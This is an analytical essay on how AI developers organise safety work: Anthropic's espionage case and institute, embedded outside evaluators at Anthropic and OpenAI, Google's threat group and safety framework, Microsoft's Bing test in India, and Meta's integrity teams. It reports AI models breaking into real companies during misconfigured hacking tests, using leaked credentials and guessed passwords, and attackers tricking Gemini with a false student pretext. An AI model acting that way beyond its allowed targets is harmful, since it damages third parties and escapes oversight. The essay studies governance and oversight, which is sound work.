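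An evaluator's finding is therefore one part of a judgement about risks and benefits. When the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This seems sensible, since a company under commercial pressure will find "the others are just as dangerous" the easiest argument to believe.

The judgement is also getting harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. The conclusion therefore depends more on who makes those assessments when the tests are inconclusive.

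### GTG-1002, from detection to policy

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations around the world. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The company published the case in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

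During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The Threat Intelligence team didn't have to wait for a Risk Report or a board meeting, because closing accounts is part of its ordinary work. The ten days count from detection, so they exclude the time the group was active before then. The public, including companies that might have been watching for something similar, learned of the activity roughly two months after Anthropic did.

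Afterwards Anthropic expanded its detection tools and developed better classifiers for malicious activity. The case had a clear effect on this part of the system, which is the part closest to the investigators.

The investigation's effect on capability assessments is harder to find. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had already shown the models' cyber abilities doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how fast those abilities had developed at scale. So the investigators learned something about the speed of development that the tests had not fully shown. Yet the July 2026 policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. It covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and its notes on those revisions don't mention a cyber threshold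 either.

Anthropic still studies these risks, and a Risk Report can cover subjects that are not in the table. At OpenAI, though, the framework required stronger safeguards once Astra reached Critical in the cybersecurity category. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, so the officer and the chief executive would decide how much weight to give an equally alarming result. A state-backed espionage campaign seems like a good reason to write one. Anthropic may have decided that the harm, though serious, fell short of the existential threats and global destabilisation that its policy means by catastrophic risk.

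### The Red Team joins an institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. It put Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, in charge of the unit and named him head of public benefit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), two other teams joined the institute: Societal Impacts, which collects data on how people use Claude, and Economic Research, which studies AI's effects on business and work. Anthropic planned to hire more people for all three teams.

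The evaluators gained a larger public platform. They already had a blog for their work on biological risk, hacking competitions and a robot dog, which Anthropic hoped would help policymakers, civil society and other researchers. An institute led by a founder can reach many more of those readers. Its separation from the Public Policy team, which drafts proposals for lawmakers, may also make its findings easier to trust. Publication also gives the evaluators some protection inside the company, since executives can't quietly ignore a danger that their own staff have just made public.

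The evaluators may have lost some closeness to release decisions. In 2025 they worked partly inside research, where they could hear informally that a model was behaving oddly. Their new colleagues are economists and social scientists, whose findings rarely need to arrive before a launch date. If there is time for only a good paper or a release test, an institute has more reason than a research department to choose the paper. A Red Team that hears about models late would be in a worse position to stop a release, even if it publishes well.

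None of this has necessarily happened. The policy still requires internal experts to write the risk assessments, whichever team they belong to, and Clark can presumably get the chief executive's attention easily. Anthropic also seems to want the Institute to stay in touch with the people who build the models. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that one recruit, Zoë Hitzig, is "joining to connect our economics work to model training and development." But SiliconANGLE describes the Red Team as a group that studies cybersecurity, citing a search for flaws in the Firefox browser, and doesn't mention the release tests that Heaton was recruiting for a year earlier.

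### Tests that attacked real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use. The evaluations were misconfigured, and the incidents dated back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

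The earliest of these incidents happened at least three months before the disclosure. The breaches may have gone unnoticed for less time than that, because Anthropic may have known about some of them well before it told the public. Anthropic disclosed them ten days after OpenAI established that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. That news may have prompted Anthropic to review its old tests. If so, the discovery owed more to OpenAI's incident than to Anthropic's own monitoring.

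The division of labour helps to explain how this could happen. Threat investigators track customers' activity. The Red Team tests whether a model can carry out an attack, so a break-in looks at first like a successful test, and someone else has to notice that the target is real. Safeguards Research was developing ways to monitor misbehaving models, which is a different job from reading a monitor's alerts every night.

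Anthropic knew that it needed to monitor its own work more closely. The policy that took effect three weeks before the disclosure includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would gather the logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic tied this plan to models that can automate research, but the breaches suggest that it needed at least part of the plan sooner, for models that could already hack. OpenAI had made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face attack.

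In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that month. By comparison, Safeguards Research started with ten people. Product engineers know the systems that need fixing, and with 150 of them the work should not be short of staff. But much reliability and privacy work has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could return the engineers to product work as quickly as it moved them.

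### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said that he had repeatedly seen, in himself, at Anthropic and in wider society, how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not accuse the company of a particular unsafe decision in the letter. He wanted to turn to writing and was thinking about studying poetry.

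Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left in early September and warned more bluntly that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up money by leaving.

Neither Sharma nor Coxon blamed Anthropic's structure. Sharma's team worked beside the people who could use its results, about as well placed as a safety team can be, yet he still described pressure to compromise. Coxon's fear was about the technology, and moving him to another team would hardly have addressed it. Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which is structured very differently. The anonymous reporting channels don't help much here because they deal with breaches of the policy, and someone may think the policy's requirements are too weak.

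### Evaluators from outside

On 12 September, days after Coxon's departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its central proposal, that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

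METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports from outside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* explains that, for the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is generous access for an outside reviewer, but a reviewer can only ask about things it has some reason to suspect, and someone working inside the company may overhear things that a reviewer would not think to ask about.

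On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were embedded at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Within METR, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

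The right to publish took some negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could make public. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face.

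Gyges had argued in September, before these terms were public, that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few people and some of them have close friends at AI companies. METR discloses that its office is in a research centre that also hosts staff from those companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

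The October terms partly answer this. METR doesn't need permission to publish a damaging conclusion, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. The objection about authority still stands, because METR's six can't hold up a release. They can embarrass Anthropic, which may matter a good deal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot send its examiners away.

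OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement involving four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, sent six people for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

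Apollo's terms are the easiest to set beside METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; for others, OpenAI has to know before a substantive conversation |
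| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; a finding from a staff conversation needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a real protection, but readers would learn only that some information is missing.

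In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors and the value of their projects but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

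He seems to be right about the promise. OpenAI's assessors work on agreed projects, while Anthropic's METR team has something closer to a job. Agreed projects suit questions that someone already knows to ask, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers. They are much less likely to turn up a misconfigured test that nobody has noticed, like those both companies missed in 2026.

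The rule about staff contact may matter most. If an OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's list wants to warn the assessors, the company will hear about the contact before they can discuss the warning itself. Korbak's dismissal, six weeks before the programme began, may make employees more hesitant to come forward.

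## Google and Microsoft: central units alongside product teams

Google and Microsoft put AI into so many products that no single team could follow all of them closely. Google's Gemini models answer questions in its search engine, help people write in Gmail and run on phones, and other businesses rent them through Google Cloud. Microsoft uses models, many of them from OpenAI, in its Bing search engine, its office software and its Azure cloud service. Both companies run central units and also give staff in the product lines some of the work:

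| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating real actors | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Microsoft Threat Analysis Center and other security researchers |
| Testing models | Google DeepMind and outside partners | AI Red Team |
| Company rules | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and safety council | Office of Responsible AI |
| Approving a new model | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | A joint board with OpenAI (as of 2023) |
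| Work in the product lines | Launch reviews for each application | "Division leads" and "champs" |

Even so, at each company a model has reached outsiders without the approval it should have had. One reached Bing users in India in 2022, and the other reached the computer systems of three companies in 2026.

### Google's threat group

The Google Threat Intelligence Group investigates hackers, spies and propagandists, including those who use Gemini. Google created it by combining its Threat Analysis Group, which tracked government-backed attackers, with a team from Mandiant. Mandiant is a security firm that Google bought in 2022, and its staff help companies that have just been hacked.

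Anthropic's investigators mainly see what people do with Claude, whereas Google's also see what happens to the victims. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases, activity in Gemini and the group's own research. An investigator could read a hacker's requests to Gemini and later recognise the resulting program on a Mandiant client's network.

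That same month Google announced that the group had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers) that it believed had been developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. A team that monitored only Gemini could have caught the attacker only if the attacker had used Gemini. This is decent evidence for a central group with several kinds of data, though it is Google's own account and no one can verify that the attack would otherwise have happened.

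Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first reported on misuse of Gemini in January 2025. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) followed in November with a new finding, malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while it runs. Further issues came out in February and May 2026, and another by September. Regular reports help preserve what investigators have learned after they leave.

Google also sells this kind of intelligence. The reports appear on Google Cloud's website beside an invitation to request a demonstration. Paying customers probably make it harder for a Gemini manager to cut the group's funding. They also give the group a commercial reason to publicise alarming findings about hackers, which are good advertising, but no such reason to publicise alarming findings about Gemini.

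### From an account to the model

iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes a trick from the November report. Hackers posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of data. A model that helps students with these exercises may also help someone who has a real target.

Once the group has identified such an actor, Google can disable the actor's accounts. Google (2026) reported in February that it had done this and had also strengthened its security controls and the Gemini models. Closing an account can take minutes, but the hacker may open another. A classifier that recognises the student story could protect several products at once, but it would also annoy some real students. Retraining the model is likely to take longest, and the investigators need the people who build Gemini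 to do it.

Those people work at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and don't have to wait for the public report. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, the threat group produced its report with DeepMind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* also credits both groups with the February 2026 findings.

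It is harder to find out who at DeepMind has to act on a finding, how soon they must act, and whether the finding can lead to a new test of what Gemini can do. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage case also leaves unclear whether a finding can lead to a new test of what its models can do.

### DeepMind's councils and the framework

DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models, according to Google's yearly update on AI responsibility (Google, 2026). Products that use the models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and some by forums for particular applications. The Launch Review forum can refuse a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend that leadership refuse one.

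Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that works across teams, monitors new risks, reviews safety assessments and puts safeguards in place. Another body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The forum is the obvious place to take a warning before a launch, but it is less obvious where someone should take a worry about a model that is halfway through a test.

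Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, covers severe risks from the most capable models. It defines critical capability levels, which are capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. The April version added lower, "tracked" levels in some fields. In a later update to an older announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said these would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. The threat group's evidence could be especially useful for these lower levels. If mediocre hackers are already getting real help from Gemini, the group should be able to see this in their requests before a test for catastrophic attacks detects it.

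ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarises the main rule as requiring an internal governance body to approve a documented safety case before DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. OpenAI has so far called safety cases an aspiration, so Google's rule is stronger on paper. But Google staff write the case, and other Google staff judge it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds the new governance section thin and accountability to outsiders limited, though it welcomes the tracked levels and a higher security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

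### Three break-ins during a test

In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, was testing its hacking skills. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise with fictional companies as targets, but the model had unintended internet access. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini got into the real company's service by guessing a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the company's name, found other firms' login details in public repositories, and used them.

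Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the sites were part of the test. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google doesn't class the behaviour as misalignment because, it says, the model stopped on its own in all three cases and caused no harm.

Google told the three companies and notified the authorities, but it didn't tell the public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. This is a generous reading, because a check that takes effect after the model has entered another company's system may limit the damage but doesn't prevent the break-in.

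Irregular says it informed all the affected laboratories in late July. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions on 18 September, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complained that Google had kept the matter quiet for months. It is uncertain whether Google had known for months. If it first heard from Irregular, its staff had missed three break-ins by their own model for about two months, which is arguably worse than keeping quiet.

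Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the episode to human error. Irregular, which ran the test, was best placed to notice traffic leaving it. Still, someone at Google should have known what Gemini was doing, though it is hard to say who. The threat group looks for outsiders who attack people, and Irregular was a partner with permission to test. DeepMind's evaluators, like Anthropic's, could have mistaken a break-in for a good score. The Launch Review forum approves releases, not tests. Google's security engineers mainly protect Google, and the victims were other companies. All of these groups could have done their jobs well and still missed what Gemini was doing. Adkins spoke for Google afterwards, but that doesn't show her department was meant to be watching in May.

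Six months earlier, the threat group had reported that hackers were passing off real targets as capture-the-flag exercises. In Irregular's test, Gemini mistook real targets for part of such an exercise. The hackers lied to the model and the testers misled it by accident, but in both cases it failed to tell real targets from an exercise. An investigator who had worked on the hackers who posed as students might have asked Irregular whether its invented company names belonged to anyone. Nothing suggests that the threat group helped plan the test.

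### Microsoft's central offices and its champs

Microsoft described its arrangement in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Office of Responsible AI maintains the company's rules and works with the product groups. Each group has a vice-president accountable for responsible AI, as well as division leads and champs who help their colleagues apply the rules. Difficult questions go up to a Responsible AI Council. In 2023 its chairs were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive in charge of AI.

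A champ on the Bing team can hear about a planned feature months before a central office would. But the champ works with people who want to launch the feature, and probably reports to one of them.

The AI Red Team, which Microsoft set up in 2018, is independent of both the product groups and the people who build the underlying models. Its members attack AI systems to find out how they fail. They repeat their attempts because a request that a model refuses once may succeed the next time. Microsoft wants both the model itself and the finished product tested, since the product may have weaknesses of its own. In 2023 Microsoft was still setting up processes to make sure that the team examined every high-risk generative product. These processes depend on someone first classifying a product as high-risk.

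Microsoft's investigators work elsewhere in the company. The Threat Analysis Center, which grew out of Miburo, a firm Microsoft bought in 2022, studies influence campaigns by states such as Russia, China and Iran. Other security researchers track hacking groups. In February 2024 these researchers and OpenAI jointly exposed five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the accounts. Working together made it easier to identify the users, because Microsoft knew the groups from years of following their attacks and OpenAI had records of their activity on its services.

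Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team, which helped product staff work out what the company's principles meant for a particular design. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and roughly seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023 as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs, a month after it launched a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, but lost some of the people who helped designers apply them.

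Since then, Microsoft has relied on central rules and reviews, with the leads and champs applying them to its products. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has separate sections on deployment safety and on a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies programme, which gives closer attention to uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as use in a product. Staff documented for the board the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft then did its own safety review of the product. For GPT-4 in Bing, the joint board's review should have come before Microsoft's.

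In June 2024, *The New York Times* published an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the allegation little weight, noting that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw had told the *Times* that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did.

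*The New Yorker* reported more details in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #16*. An employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had not mentioned it during the many hours of briefing she had just attended. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it "was kind of completely ignored."

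Nobody has published an account of who at Microsoft approved the test. A regional launch could get past the rule because OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, which left the board no technical means of holding it back. OpenAI also had no authority over Bing's managers. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead.

The Bing team may not have thought of it as a release. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". After two years of testing, the team could have seen a better model as an ordinary update. Under the joint rule, however, it was the first deployment of the most capable model either company had.

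Some of Microsoft's statements are easier to defend than Shaw's denial. Bing's chat feature may indeed have started with older models. Microsoft also wrote in its 2023 summit paper that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review, which could be true of the public launch. But readers could not have learned from either statement that people in India had used GPT-4 before the review.

People at OpenAI apparently disagreed about what the board had to review. Particle News reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts a similar allegation from late 2022, that Altman told OpenAI's directors a safety panel had approved features of a coming model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked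 for the documents and reportedly found that the most controversial features had not been approved. If these accounts are right, a product manager at Microsoft who asked OpenAI whether GPT-4 needed a review could have received different answers from different people.

### What users in India had already noticed

The best argument for testing in one country first is that problems appear while few people are exposed to them, as happened in India. Fortune (2023) found that users there had apparently encountered the chatbot's disturbing behavior months before it became widely known. Their complaints, which seem to date from November 2022, were on Microsoft's own website. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, had a long conversation with the new Bing, in which it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape its search engine and told him it loved him.

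Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had informed the new Bing, but it evidently hadn't learned enough. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that reducing the strange and inaccurate answers might take time, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The safeguards Microsoft later listed for Bing Chat included a limit on the number of exchanges in a session, because long conversations tended to drift. A product team is better placed than a central office to think of a simple change like this.

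The local knowledge existed, but it is unclear who was responsible for using it. Customer support handled complaints, Bing's engineers ran the chatbot, OpenAI had made the model, and the Deployment Safety Board couldn't follow up on a test it had never approved. Thezvi adds that the damage outlasted the test because companies train later models on text that includes accounts of Sydney.

One named person at Microsoft with authority over every use of GPT-4 might have done more good than the joint board. The Bing team would have needed that person's approval before switching the model on in India, and the same person could have received the complaints. Google could have required someone to approve each outside test of Gemini and read the test's logs. But both companies run so many products and tests that requests would soon back up, and product managers would start looking for reasons to exempt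 their own small trials.

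## Meta: risk work in product and regional teams

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It has long left much of its work on harm to product teams and to staff assigned to particular countries. Because of leaks, testimony and a UN inquiry, outsiders know more about how this worked than they know about similar work at any other AI developer. Most of that evidence concerns social media, where the company decides whether to remove harmful posts and how widely to show them. The evidence about AI models begins in 2023 and is much more limited.

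The comparison between Facebook and AI companies is limited because chatbot conversations are private. Anyone in Myanmar who read Burmese could see a hateful post on Facebook and report it, but an AI company can't rely on bystanders and has to find more of the misuse itself.

### Myanmar (social media)

Many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) estimates that 20 million of the country's 50 million people used the platform. Nationalists and soldiers used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the military began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

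A Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow, published in August 2018, found that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 there were about 60, or roughly one for every 330,000 users, and most of them worked for a contractor in Kuala Lumpur. Facebook had no employees in Myanmar.

Facebook had received warnings for years. Aela Callan, a documentary maker, met its head of communications and policy in November 2013 and described the hate speech she had seen. She said nobody he put her in touch with could deal with the problem. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, said in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Callan and Madden both knew the country, but neither warning quickly led to more reviewers or to a change in how Facebook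 spread posts.

In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack them, and warned Muslims of the reverse. Six Myanmar organisations later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that their alarm had taken more than four days to reach him. It got through because they knew senior people at the company. The UN's fact-finding mission used the ordinary reporting tool four times to report a post that targeted a human rights defender. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rules. A contact at the company finally got it removed.

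Staff at headquarters couldn't read the posts, so a larger team there would not have solved this alone. Facebook's translation software turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a sentence about rainbows. When Facebook banned a slur for Muslims, it also removed harmless posts, because the slur is also part of the Burmese word for chickpeas.

The reviewers who did know Burmese judged one reported post at a time. They could delete a post but not change the software that had shown it to a million people. They were also poorly placed to recognise a campaign. *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a covert military operation that ran pages about pop stars and other popular subjects, then used the audience to spread hatred. A reviewer looking at a singer's page had no reason to suspect the army. Threat investigators could use account records to connect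 the pages, but they needed Burmese speakers to tell them what the pages were for.

Facebook needed both groups, and it needed someone with authority over the product to listen to them. Intelligence services with regional desks have the same problem of combining local knowledge with records that cross borders.

The UN mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and wanted an independent examination of how far posts had led to discrimination and violence. Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, which worked on it from May to September 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that Facebook paid for the work but BSR kept editorial control. It concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment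 in Myanmar* (2018) calls the assessment "anodyne" and disputes the press's reading of it as an admission of fault. Neither the UN mission nor BSR measured how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

In a later update to its statement on the assessment, Facebook (2018) wrote that it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018.

### Civic Integrity and the dispute over its end (social media)

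Facebook also had a central team for political harms, called Civic Integrity and led by Samidh Chakrabarti. It worked on election interference, misinformation and incitement in many countries. Unlike the reviewers in Kuala Lumpur, it could study a problem across the company and propose changes to the product. *Time* later reported that its members had promised to put the public's interest before Facebook's, which probably made them better analysts but also harder to manage.

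It still depended on others to adopt its proposals. Internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 describe a plan to stop favouring posts that were predicted to be widely reshared, since these were often false or divisive. According to a colleague's 2020 note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change beyond health and civic subjects if it materially reduced the interactions Facebook was trying to increase. Although the analysts could quantify the harm, he had to weigh it against the product's growth.

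In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity and moved its members to other teams. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, left the following year with thousands of internal documents. In October 2021 she told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dissolution had convinced her the company would not invest enough to keep Facebook from being dangerous. She also connected the dissolution with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days after the interview, she testified in the Senate that Facebook had made its settings safer before the election and reversed many of the changes afterwards.

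Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity work, replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger central one so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. He said the work continued. Facebook also said it had kept some election measures in place into 2021.

Like the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, this one is hard to settle, because people and tasks can survive a merger even if the team's priorities do not. A group that handles elections, health and spam must rank them each week, and ranking elections third may not hurt anyone in the group. However, Haugen's timeline doesn't prove that the merger contributed to 6 January. Facebook was relaxing its emergency settings in the same weeks, and an intact Civic Integrity team might also have failed to prevent that.

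Her testimony about her next job is better evidence on resources. She moved to a central team that investigated espionage on the platform. Its central placement gave it data from every country, but it had too few investigators. She told senators that the team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and that it avoided building even a simple detection tool because the tool would have found many more.

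### How Facebook ranked countries (social media)

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake accounts and fake "likes" until Facebook fired her in September 2020, had to decide herself which countries to focus on. In 2018 she found that most of the accounts that liked posts by Honduras's president, Juan Orlando Hernández, were fake. *The Guardian*, which published her story in 2021, put the share at 78% over one six-week period. Someone who helped run the president's page also controlled hundreds of the fake accounts. Facebook took nearly a year to remove the network. It took 14 months to remove one in Azerbaijan, where the ruling party's supporters used thousands of fake pages to harass the opposition.

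Zhang said Facebook acted faster on the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland. When she raised the problem with Rosen, he told her that the company faced hundreds or thousands of types of abuse and should start with the "top countries, top priority areas" and work its way down. Investigators did not dispute her findings about Honduras, but they had more urgent work, and Honduras was not among the top countries.

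Haugen's documents show that Facebook formally sorted countries into tiers by how closely it would watch their elections, according to The Verge. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier and got war rooms and constant monitoring. Countries in the bottom tier got help mainly when someone escalated a problem.

Facebook rejected Zhang's description of its priorities. It said that it had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts worldwide and had specialist teams for this work. It also had to set some priorities, because an investigator who spends a month on Honduras can't spend it on India. But if the company prioritizes by size and public attention, it will keep missing the places where it also has the fewest local staff, such as Myanmar before 2017. A permanent desk for Central America would have put Honduras first, but its staff would still have needed Zhang's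 method for spotting fake likes and had to persuade someone at headquarters to act.

Zhang did much of this work outside her assigned job, with little supervision, and wrote that she had made decisions by herself that affected national leaders. When she left, much of what she knew about unfinished cases was recorded mainly in a long farewell memo.

### Responsible AI and the automated reviews

Meta's Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, tried to find problems in the company's AI systems, such as software that treated some groups of people unfairly. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before anything changed. After job cuts earlier in 2023, Meta broke up the team that November. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the members would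 continue to support responsible AI across the company.

The move put these analysts in product lines, with the usual advantages and conflicts of interest. Meta has not published enough about the team's results before and after the move to show whether the advantages or the conflicts mattered more. The team did not mainly study catastrophic risk, so its end is weak evidence of how Meta assessed weapons or cyberattacks.

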